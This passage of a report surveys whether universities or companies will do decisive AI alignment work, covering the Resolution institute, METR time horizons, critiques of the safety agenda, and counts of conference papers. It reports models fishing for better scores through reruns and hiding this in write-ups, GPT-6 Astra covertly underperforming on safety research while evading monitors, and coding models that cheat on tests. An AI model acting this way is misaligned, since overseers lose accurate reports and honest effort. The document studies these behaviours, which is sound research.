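People who hold this view disagree about what the central problems are. The 2023 commenter names the implicit interests of all humanity as the missing topic, while Nguyen and Barnett would also count work on making superintelligent AI follow instructions. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from 2023, is about systems too capable for people to supervise reliably. It predicts that the solution will come from experiments and casts doubt on mathematical approaches. Nate Soares, in *How Various Plans Miss The Hard Bits Of The Alignment Challenge*, worries that a system's abilities will suddenly extend to many new tasks while its alignment does not. Wentworth's examples involve feedback that nobody can trust. Dai's *Problems I’ve tried to legibilize* lists problems including the concentration of power after advanced AI and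 whether AI systems can reason competently about philosophy.

A university group that studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one would therefore be working on a central problem by the definition in *Nobody's on the ball*, but probably not by Soares's or Dai's. Counting the papers in each strand can test the prediction only after someone chooses a definition of the central problems.

Under the definition based on supervision, the prediction would be wrong if many university groups with no connection to safety organisations took up scalable oversight and kept working on it as models improved. Under the 2023 commenter's version, it would be wrong if universities steadily produced dissertations on autonomous agents and the interests of humanity. Dai's version is harder to test, because a problem that many academics take up has probably become legible already. But Dai published a list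 of problems in November 2025, so in a few years anyone can check whether academics are working on them.

The other half of the view, that publishable work on present models will not help with the central problems, needs technical evidence. Researchers could develop a method for detecting or preventing misbehaviour on one generation of models, then apply it unchanged to much stronger ones. They could plant flaws in some of the stronger models so that they know the right answer. Success over several generations would be strong evidence against the claim that such methods work only on weak models. It would be weaker evidence against Soares's view, because he expects alignment to fail at a jump in ability that may not yet have happened.

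## The view that the decisive work will stay in companies and specialised institutes

Some alignment researchers expect that the work that determines whether very capable AI is safe will happen at the companies that build it, or at a few institutes with enough money to keep up. On this view, universities might publish many good papers and still have little influence on the outcome, because they lack full-time engineers and early access to the newest models, and they work more slowly.

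### The case for companies

A safety method that works on one generation of models can fail on the next, so someone has to test it on the newest models, which the companies have first. Company staff can also watch a model change during training, as the Qwen Team did, while a student who downloads the model sees only the finished version.

Such tests also take a lot of engineering, including building realistic tasks, keeping training runs going and tracing odd results through large amounts of code. A company can assign experienced engineers to this for months, while in a university group most of it falls to PhD students, who are still learning and have to turn the work into papers. Publication is also slow. A group that submits to NeurIPS in May presents its results in December, often after the companies have replaced the models it tested.

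People who accept all this can still doubt that companies will use their advantages well. The founders of Resolution, a nonprofit that opened in June 2026, believe that most safety research in companies has narrowed to a few approaches, nearly all experimental, and that urgent work on current models draws company researchers away from longer-term alternatives. Their answer is a large independent institute, and Resolution is the most prominent new example.

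### Resolution

Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, founded Resolution with colleagues from there and from Timaeus, a small alignment nonprofit. Irving had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and done important early work on RLHF. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, had given up tenure in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Nguyen and Barnett's list of groups working directly on superintelligence includes Resolution under its original name, Sequent. Some of the founders came from the government team that ran The Alignment Project, so they had already paid academics to enter the field before they chose to build an institute.

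In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Of this, $108 million is unconditional, and the rest depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the research needs. The funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026). The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, while an ordinary research proposal may wait six months for an answer. By comparison, the same funder gave two Canadian professors $412,500 over two years, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). Other institutes are also growing, on a smaller scale. FAR.AI, for example, obtained commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures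 Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

Resolution's founders want better reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations nobody can control. Those reasons might come from a better scientific understanding of how neural networks learn, or from an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method such as debate reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training and data. Nobody has such a proof for neural networks, and the founders do not expect to find one. They hope to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then move real training closer to those assumptions.

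The founders expect progress in one area to fill gaps in another. For example, researchers might use game theory to show that debate is safe once both AIs play their best strategies, but that result would be useless if ordinary training never reached those strategies. Learning theory could help determine whether training would reach them. The founders argue that if separate organisations exchanged ideas only every six months, and superintelligence arrived in a few years, there would be time for very few exchanges.

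The bet also depends on automation. AI agents can now produce far more experiments and arguments than people can check, and the founders think theory will help sort them, because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". An idea would have to hold up under both mathematical argument and experiment. The founders admit that their proofs will be about simplified models, that AI systems make hard-to-catch mistakes, and that automation may not work in time.

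Resolution plans no large training runs. It will spend its computing budget on AI reasoning and on small and medium-sized experiments, so a university group could in principle do much of the same research. The argument for an institute therefore depends less on testing the newest models than on speed, money for AI agents and having the right people in one place. That argument is untested, and the founders say that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how deep learning works at the frontier.

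Resolution is hiring theorists, experimental researchers and engineers, as well as philosophers, whose posts are advertised in *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*. It will pay well above academic levels, though it won't match the shares that companies offer. In its launch post, Resolution aimed for 40 to 80 staff within two years, and a later advertisement on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* gives a figure of more than 60 within six months. It does not plan to hire people early enough in their careers to need substantial mentoring.

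### The timing argument

The length of academic training is another reason to doubt that universities will matter much. A PhD takes about five years in many American departments. Munger's *Saving Academics from Themselves* gives a figure of six years, with another six to eight before tenure. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years will think a student who starts now will finish too late.

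The best-known numbers come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

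Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold each year. If the trend held, the horizon would be about seven working weeks by late 2027 and more than a working year by late 2028, when a student who started in autumn 2027 would be in their second year. Over a five-year PhD it would grow about 100,000-fold, to some 1,400 years of work, which mainly shows that nobody can sensibly extend the trend that far. But the first two years are enough for the argument, because by then the horizon would already cover most of the tasks that professors give to new students.

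The companies' plans support this view. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028 and expects that it could work on alignment too, though for now people still set the priorities and judge the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is evidence that AI is already speeding up progress considerably. As summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase was probably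 due to AI doing research. If that continues, an extra hundred graduate students may add little to what a company can do with agents.

The argument is too pessimistic in treating the length of a PhD as the delay before a student is useful. Students publish long before they graduate, and those already in a group can change subject within months. They can also use agents, although few could use them as heavily as company staff. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some OpenAI researchers run up agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day, a rate that would use up the two Canadian professors' grant in 18 days.

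Time horizons are also harder to interpret than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR-style data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but recent progress is less affected because difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length above 30 minutes.

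A more serious doubt is whether the forecasts hold for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. One extrapolation predicted that in September 2026 models would complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. Agents look better by a looser standard. Udinmwen reports that they finished 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which may be further ahead.

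### Whether AI can do the research

Finishing a set task is different from finding something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tested the second ability by asking two models to invent a method for the later stages of training. Epoch measured their results against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on it. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

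GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its method slowed training considerably, and Epoch credited it with 15% after adjusting for this. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. Newer models that had probably learned the human method in training did better, but still fell short of it.

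This was one task, and AI has improved quickly since the two models appeared. The misleading write-ups may matter more for alignment than the low scores, because somebody has to check every result. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also found that engineering was the easier part. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both papers.

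METR found a similar weakness in judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing good tests and weighing arguments without known answers are a large part of alignment research, so these results support the warning by Bowkis and colleagues that the field's fuzzy tasks will be hard to automate.

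Models may also do alignment research badly when they could do it well. In OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as capabilities research, but only about 10% on matched tasks presented as safety research. The model did not disclose the difference, which went along with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. This finding weakens the hope that agents will soon do alignment research unsupervised, but OpenAI could follow the gap as it grew during training, which few university groups could have done.

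For now, agents seem to reduce the need for people who can run experiments more than the need for people who can judge whether the results mean anything. Resolution's founders say researchers acquire this judgement through long experience and intensive mentoring, but they do not plan to provide much mentoring themselves. They acknowledge that this may harm younger researchers' opportunities and have asked for ideas, such as postdoc-like posts for people with their own research agendas. Munger, a political scientist writing about social science, argues that even a path to fully automated research will need human experts with enough breadth to check the work along the way.

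Universities are the obvious place to train such experts, but students have usually learned judgement by doing the routine work that agents are taking over. A department could have students check agents' results instead. Nobody yet knows whether students would learn as much that way.

### Who checks the companies

If the decisive work takes place inside companies, people outside still need a way to check it. Freedman and Hadfield objected that companies disclose their own failures only when they choose to, and outside evaluators do not fully solve this problem. METR had unusually good access for its Anthropic assessment, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk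 and describe what was missing. But readers cannot check how well the evidence supports the estimate that progress has doubled in speed, and METR's own researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret it.

METR (2026) faced similar limits when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. A professor who wanted the same access would probably have to accept similar terms. If a critical paper ended that access, tenure would at least protect the professor's job, whereas an organisation that exists to evaluate frontier models would lose more.

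Resolution's founders gave as one reason for staying independent that, if they found only obstacles to alignment, they expected it to be easier to say so loudly from outside a company. Their independence is limited, though, because Coefficient Giving is initially their only funder. They also expect a great deal of new philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's stock market listing. Part of the budget of any institute that accepts this money would depend on the commercial success of the companies whose models it studies.

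## The view that the prevailing safety agenda is wrong for universities

Optimists and sceptics about academic alignment research mostly accept the safety organisations' list of problems and disagree about whether universities can solve them. Other academics object to the list itself. They think it puts possible catastrophes ahead of harms that AI already causes, leaves out the question of who controls the technology, or relies too heavily on changes to the models. They don't want universities to adopt the agenda as it stands, though few of them want alignment research to stop.

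### Whose harm counts as a safety problem

Silva and Oduro argue that to define safety around catastrophe is to decide whose suffering matters. AI companies' safety policies concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set thresholds beyond which a company must add safeguards to a model. Most have no threshold for discrimination, so a company could find that its model treats Black users worse in hiring or housing and not be required to act under its safety policy. Silva and Oduro name Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions.

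Silva and Oduro are concerned with harms that are already well documented. For example, a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for care, and language models have made racist judgements about people based on their dialect. Silva and Oduro draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as if he stood for all of humanity. In their reading, researchers call a harm a catastrophe when it would reach that man too, and bias when it falls on Black people. They quote the opposite view from Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who argued in 2023 that once everyone is extinct all other issues "cease to even matter".

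Their most telling example is the finding, from several studies, that two safety measures, toxicity filters and alignment training, harm some users, especially speakers of African American English. A model that mistakes ordinary speech for abuse is failing its user, yet the researchers presented these findings as ethics rather than safety. In Silva and Oduro's survey, only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

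Part of the divide between safety and ethics research follows from the survey's classification rules, which usually place research on bias under ethics. The survey acknowledges this and also checked the wording of papers in every category. Of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described the racial harm in safety terms. The evidence that safety crowds out other work is weaker, because ethics kept a steady 5–7% of accepted papers while safety grew. If crowding out is happening, it is probably in funding and policy, which the survey did not measure.

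### Alignment methods as tools of censorship

Alignment methods work for whoever controls the model. Ball and Hackemann (2026) point out in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that the methods do not guarantee that the intentions they serve are good.

They give examples from each stage at which a developer can shape a model's answers. Before training, the developer chooses the text the model will learn from, and Chinese companies remove politically unwelcome material, partly by matching keywords. The developer then trains the model to refuse certain requests. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Once the model is in use, the developer can add hidden instructions or filter its answers.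 Financial Times journalists saw a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. In the United States, Elon Musk's company apparently changed the hidden instructions of its chatbot, Grok, to bring its answers closer to his opinions.

Filtering the training text has the deepest effect, because a model can't repeat facts it never learned. But only rich organisations can retrain a model from scratch. Anyone who runs a model can change its hidden instructions in moments, though the effect is shallower.

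Ball and Hackemann still want alignment research to continue. They cite reports of suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots, and expect the stakes to rise as AI acts with less supervision. They ask researchers to build tests that detect suppressed information in models from any country, and to be more open about how others might misuse their methods. They note that ICML lets many authors meet its ethics requirement with a stock sentence.

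Ball and Hackemann's examples show that censors use alignment methods, but not that academic research has made censorship much more effective. Keyword lists and hidden instructions are simple, and governments have other options. China has kept Western models out altogether, as they acknowledge. Their worry becomes more serious if alignment research succeeds, since a method that reliably made a very capable model follow its instructions would also work for a censor.

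ICML gave the paper its 2026 award for the best position paper, a category for argued opinion. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) praise it for challenging the "comfortable assumption" that the field is a force for good. The runner-up argued that research on deepfakes neglects the victims of fake intimate images. In 2025, one of the two winning papers argued that AI safety should prioritise the future of work (AIhub, *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!*, 2025). Two people chose the 2026 winners from a list of nominations, so the awards are better evidence that a main conference welcomes such criticism than that most of its members agree with it. In 2026 a separate committee also gave an honourable mention to a technical study of lie detectors for language models.

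### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that safety work should focus on the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests will always be a weak defence, because the harm usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A request for a persuasive email might come from a marketing department or from a criminal who wants to steal passwords. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training help protect people from the criminal whether or not he uses AI.

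In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also doubt the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to do it. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would, in their view, alarm its owner long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. If AI is a normal technology, they expect discrimination, job losses, inequality and the concentration of power to matter far more than misalignment.

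On this view, much of the most useful university research would take place outside machine-learning groups. Narayanan and Kapoor want to borrow from cybersecurity, the study of how people use computers, and the engineering of systems such as aircraft. They also want funders to support research on questions that safety researchers have neglected, such as how criminals actually use AI. But they write that they "are not against model alignment", and they credit it with reducing harmful and biased answers.

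*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on LessWrong in 2026, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. A better objection is that coding models that cheat on impossible tasks are already on sale, so misbehaviour in simple settings does not reliably keep a product out of more serious ones. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accepted that models sometimes deceive people, and regarded this as an important engineering problem rather than a sign of coming disaster. The disagreement is about whether engineers will keep catching the deception as models improve.

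### What AI researchers worry about

The largest survey of AI researchers suggests that few share the safety organisations' main fear. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI preprints and analysed 4,260 replies, about 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, adds that the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities as in industry.

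The 3% figure makes concern look rarer than it is. People could name only their greatest worry, and the team sorted the answers into about 50 categories. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, loss of human agency and unspecified safety fears together account for up to 12% of answers, about as much as malicious use. Bias was the main worry of only 4.5%, so the survey supports the fairness agenda little more than alignment. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited replied, in mid-2024, well before the security incidents of 2026. About half thought that artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across most tasks, was inevitable. This group was more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%), so opinion may have moved as AI has improved.

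An earlier survey by the research organisation AI Impacts, with over 2,700 respondents, asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reported a suspicion that money from effective altruists had influenced the questions. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered that at least one survey should ask about existential risk. According to TIME's *Katja Grace*, respondents gave widely varying forecasts but agreed on the need to prioritise safety research. The two surveys' findings are compatible, since a person can worry most about misinformation and still want more research on safety.

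Polls within the safety community are biased the other way. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a 2026 poll, questioned people attending a meeting on existential risk. A commenter complained that the organisers had invited guests partly because they shared the organisers' views, and had given them memos about AI takeover to read before asking for their opinions.

### Two groups that rarely write together

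AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured this using 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then used a language model to discard accidental matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They classified papers with keywords from only one list as safety or ethics, and the 9.5% with keywords from both as mixed. They scored authors in the same way from their papers, then built a network of the 4,564 people with more than one paper, linking those who had written together.

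Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety camp or the ethics camp. If people in two camps of this size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about half. The share is lower for each camp separately, at 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because each collaboration between the camps lowers both shares. The divide also appeared in longer chains of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

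A few well-connected researchers link the safety and ethics fields. The best-connected 1% of authors appeared on 58% of the shortest chains of collaboration between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations that stayed within one field rose to 90.7%. They conclude that exchange between the fields is fragile.

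The study gives stronger evidence that the two camps are separate than that the links between them depend on a few people. When the labels were shuffled, the top 1% of people still appeared on 53% of the chains, so most of that dependence reflects how co-authorship works in general, with some professors writing papers with a great many others. The study also doesn't compare the two camps with other pairs of subfields, such as computer vision and language processing, which might look just as far apart. And 51% of the people in the network were mixed, so many already use the vocabulary of both fields, whether or not they write with both camps. The safety camp also includes many people who work on robustness in general, so the gap is not simply between researchers worried about extinction and researchers worried about discrimination.

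Roytburg and Miller link the divide to two long-running complaints. Ethics researchers object that the focus on unlikely future disasters takes money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. Engineers object that calls for justice or inclusion rarely specify what to change in a model.

### Whether the two agendas compete

The usual reply is that AI safety and AI ethics each have methods the other needs. Roytburg and Miller suggest using interpretability to find out how a model comes to discriminate. They also think the methods ethics researchers use to involve affected people in design could help settle which human values overseers should enforce. They propose benchmarks that test both whether a model resists misuse and whether it treats different groups equally, and conference tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together.

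The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AISI, 2026), an agenda that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues worked on, covers the control of highly capable AI, the assessment of AI's wider effects and the resilience of society. Listing these subjects together does not mean they will get equal funding, but it does show that people concerned with loss of control accept the other two as part of safety.

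Ball and Hackemann's argument also implies work for alignment researchers. They want outsiders to be able to find out which values a company's model follows, even if the company won't help. Detecting a political instruction that a government has hidden in a model is much like detecting a secret goal, so a university group could study both with the same model organisms.

The agendas do conflict over policy. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models and competition between developers, which spread power more widely, but admit that openness could make a superintelligence harder to control. They think compromise is easier over research funding and suggest joint studies by researchers who disagree, though a professor with five students still has to choose what those students work on.

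### What follows for uptake

Some academics will stay out of alignment by choice. More grants or computing power will not attract a fairness researcher who thinks the field mainly serves AI companies, so a forecast based on what academics have the resources to do will overestimate how many join.

Other researchers may enter the field and change what counts as alignment. A group that tests how alignment training treats speakers of African American English is studying whether a model serves its users, which is alignment in the ordinary sense of the word. A survey that used Silva and Oduro's definition would usually leave this group out, while one with a broader definition could report rapid uptake among researchers who had not changed subject. Silva and Oduro warn against reading their findings as a case for absorbing research on race into safety research on that field's existing terms.

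Publication records could show which response is more common. If people with a background in ethics research start publishing on scalable oversight or deception, the critics are joining the existing field. If they publish on censorship or unequal treatment and call it alignment, they are changing the field. If nearly all the growth comes from people who previously worked on robustness or language processing, most of the critics have probably stayed away.

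## How much alignment work the main conferences publish, and who writes it

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted 9 papers on AI safety in 2019, and ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999 in 2026, according to a public tracker of these three main conferences. A 2026 survey by Silva and Oduro covers ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. Both sources count papers on AI safety, which is a wider subject than alignment. They support the 2023 forecast that academic safety research would grow quickly, but they are weaker evidence that universities are responsible for the growth.

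### How the surveys sort papers

The surveys cover too many papers for a small team to read, so both use a language model to sort them. The model receives each paper's title and abstract, along with written definitions, and puts the paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or everything else. The tracker's makers ran this on 55,794 papers, and the model labelled 2,328 (4.2%) as safety. It then gave each safety paper a strand and a score for how central safety was to it. The makers revised their instructions several times and publish the model's reasoning for every paper, so readers can check the labels.

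Silva and Oduro sorted 69,290 papers in two stages and tested the results more formally. A cheap model first screened every paper, with instructions to keep borderline ones because dropped papers would not be checked again. It kept 3,172 as possible safety papers. A model with much longer instructions then judged whether safety was each paper's main goal, one of two equal goals or a side note. Removing the papers where safety was a side note left 2,182.

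They then repeated both stages on samples of papers with Gemma 4, a model from a different developer. They compared the labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper at the first stage, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether a borderline paper was really about safety or ethics, but kappa was only 0.46.

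A kappa of 0.46 is low for 85% agreement because about three-quarters of the papers pass the second stage. Two models that mostly answer "yes" will often agree by chance, and these figures imply chance agreement of about 72%. A statistic that is less affected by lopsided answers was 0.79, but this is still the weakest label in the study.

One of the researchers also read the title and abstract of each paper where the two models disagreed on a label that mattered to the findings. The researcher agreed with the study's model on 29 of 34 borderline papers. At the first stage, the researcher agreed with it on only 12 of 30, but in the other 18 cases the model had kept a paper it should have dropped, which the second stage was meant to remove. Nobody checked the labels on which the models agreed, so any mistakes they shared remain in the totals.

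### How fast safety research has grown

The two surveys show similar growth. The table shows the number of safety papers each year and their share of all accepted papers.

| Year | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (tracker) | Ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | not covered |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2021–22 | 79 (0.8%) | 126 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
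| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%), before NeurIPS | not covered |

The paper counts differ mainly because Silva and Oduro include seven more conferences: the general AI conference AAAI, three on language processing and three on ethics and society. The ethics conferences add only 63 safety papers over six years. For the three main conferences, both surveys start from the same number of accepted papers in 2020, 2022 and 2023 and define safety in nearly the same way. Over 2020–2025, safety made up 3.2% of papers in the tracker and 3.1% in the larger survey.

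This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both surveys gave DeepSeek models only titles and abstracts and sorted papers into almost identical classes, so they probably share some mistakes. Changing the definition affects the count much more than changing the list of conferences. The earlier survey by Roytburg and Miller defined safety more broadly. Of the papers it labelled as safety that also appear in Silva and Oduro's data, 31% are classed there as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. Some of the latter use words such as "conservative" in a technical sense unrelated to dangerous AI.

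Safety's share of conference papers hardly moved until 2023. Since then it has risen by roughly two percentage points a year, which is fast but no longer accelerating. The timing fits the 2023 forecast, because many of the papers the conferences accepted in 2024 were written in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared.

The size of the increase is less certain than the direction. Silva and Oduro calculate that safety's share of accepted papers rose about 13-fold between 2020 and 2025. Counting every possible safety paper from the first stage would have made the share about 1.5 to 2 points higher in every year. They take this as evidence that the trend is real, and it is, since the share rises by about six points on either count. But the looser count starts from a higher share, between 2% and 2.5%, so its rise to about 8% is only three- to fourfold. The 13-fold figure therefore depends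 heavily on the judgement about borderline papers, where the two models agreed least.

ICLR and ICML accepted about 7,000 papers in 2025. About 430 of those were probably on safety, since the tracker's makers found similar safety shares at all three conferences. In 2026 the two conferences accepted 999 safety papers, more than twice as many, but they also accepted 70% more papers in total. Their growth explains more of the increase in safety papers than the rise in safety's share does.

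NeurIPS 2026 meets in December, and neither survey includes it. If it accepts as many papers as in 2025, and safety papers make up the same share as at the other two conferences, it would add about 440 of them. That would bring the 2026 total to around 1,440, nearly twice the 2025 total.

Some of the growth may come from robustness groups that now attack language models instead of image classifiers, which moves their papers from Silva and Oduro's reliability class into safety. If this happened often, the reliability class's share of papers should have fallen, or grown more slowly, as safety's share rose. Silva and Oduro plan to release labels for all their classes, so others will be able to check this. Until then, the surveys are good evidence that the main conferences publish much more work on the safety of language models, and weaker evidence that many researchers have changed research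 direction.

### The organisations behind the papers

To find out who was behind the safety papers, the tracker searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for the names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an author's employer, an acknowledgement of help or funding, or a passing mention.

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a connection to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or about 16%. The number without a connection rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for about 85% of the growth between the two years.

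One paper more or less would change the 2019 figure by 11 percentage points, so all the earlier years together make a better comparison. The makers found a connection for about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers over the whole period. Leaving out 2026, that is about 450 of some 1,350, or a third. The fall to 16% in 2026 is still large. The makers estimate that they missed about 10% of the connections, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. Part of the fall could also come from an outdated list, since papers from a new safety organisation count as unconnected until someone adds the organisation to it.

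If most of the growth came from people with no earlier link to dedicated safety organisations, that would support the 2023 forecast. The tracker's figures suggest it did, but they describe papers rather than careers, so they could miss a researcher who trained at a safety organisation years ago and doesn't mention it in a new paper.

A paper without a listed connection could still come from outside a university, from a technology company, a government laboratory or a safety group that the list omits. But Maganur and Kejriwal found that university researchers appear to write most AI preprints, so most of the 804 papers probably have at least one university author, unless safety research is very unlike the rest of AI.

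University papers can also count as connected. A professor's paper does if it thanks a funder such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which 120 papers credit. If a doctoral student spends a summer at MATS and thanks it in a paper's acknowledgements, the tracker can credit that paper to MATS. The split between connected and unconnected papers therefore roughly measures how far safety research has spread beyond its original community, not the share of papers from universities.

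### Who leads and who helps

The ranking of organisations depends on whether one counts only the papers they led or all the papers they contributed to. MATS led the most, with 48, followed by Mila, an AI institute that works with Montreal's universities, with 46, and Google DeepMind, with 42. Companies come out ahead when the count includes every paper with at least one author from the organisation, with 107 papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

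Google DeepMind staff co-wrote 65 papers that someone else seems to have led. The tracker's makers think this reflects how often company researchers advise or write with outsiders. Their counting rules also exaggerate the number. They counted a company as the leader only if its own authors led the paper, but their rules for nonprofits and institutes were looser, so a paper with a single Mila author could count as Mila's.

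In AI, university researchers usually lead the papers they write with companies. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, examined 20,549 papers published between 2010 and 2023 at AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences. Of these, 1,919 had authors from both companies and other institutions, and about 80% of those had a first author from outside industry. In machine learning, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, often a student. Yamauchi and Katsurai counted every institution other than a company as academic, including government bodies and nonprofits, so the university share is somewhat lower.

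Their data also suggest which groups a list of well-known safety organisations might miss. Eight of the ten universities and academic institutes with the most joint papers were in China, and the other two were Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Carnegie Mellon. Among companies, Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba had the most joint papers. If Chinese groups have taken up safety as they have the rest of AI, the tracker would probably show much of their work as unconnected to the safety community.

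No single organisation dominates the papers. MATS led only about 2% of them. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together have authors on at most 232, or about a tenth of the total. Conference papers are therefore a poor measure of the companies' influence, but they show that a large body of safety research now exists without the companies' direct involvement.

### Universities and companies compared

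Neither survey compares how much safety work universities and companies do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* comes closest. It covers papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and compares six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington) with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It divides credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

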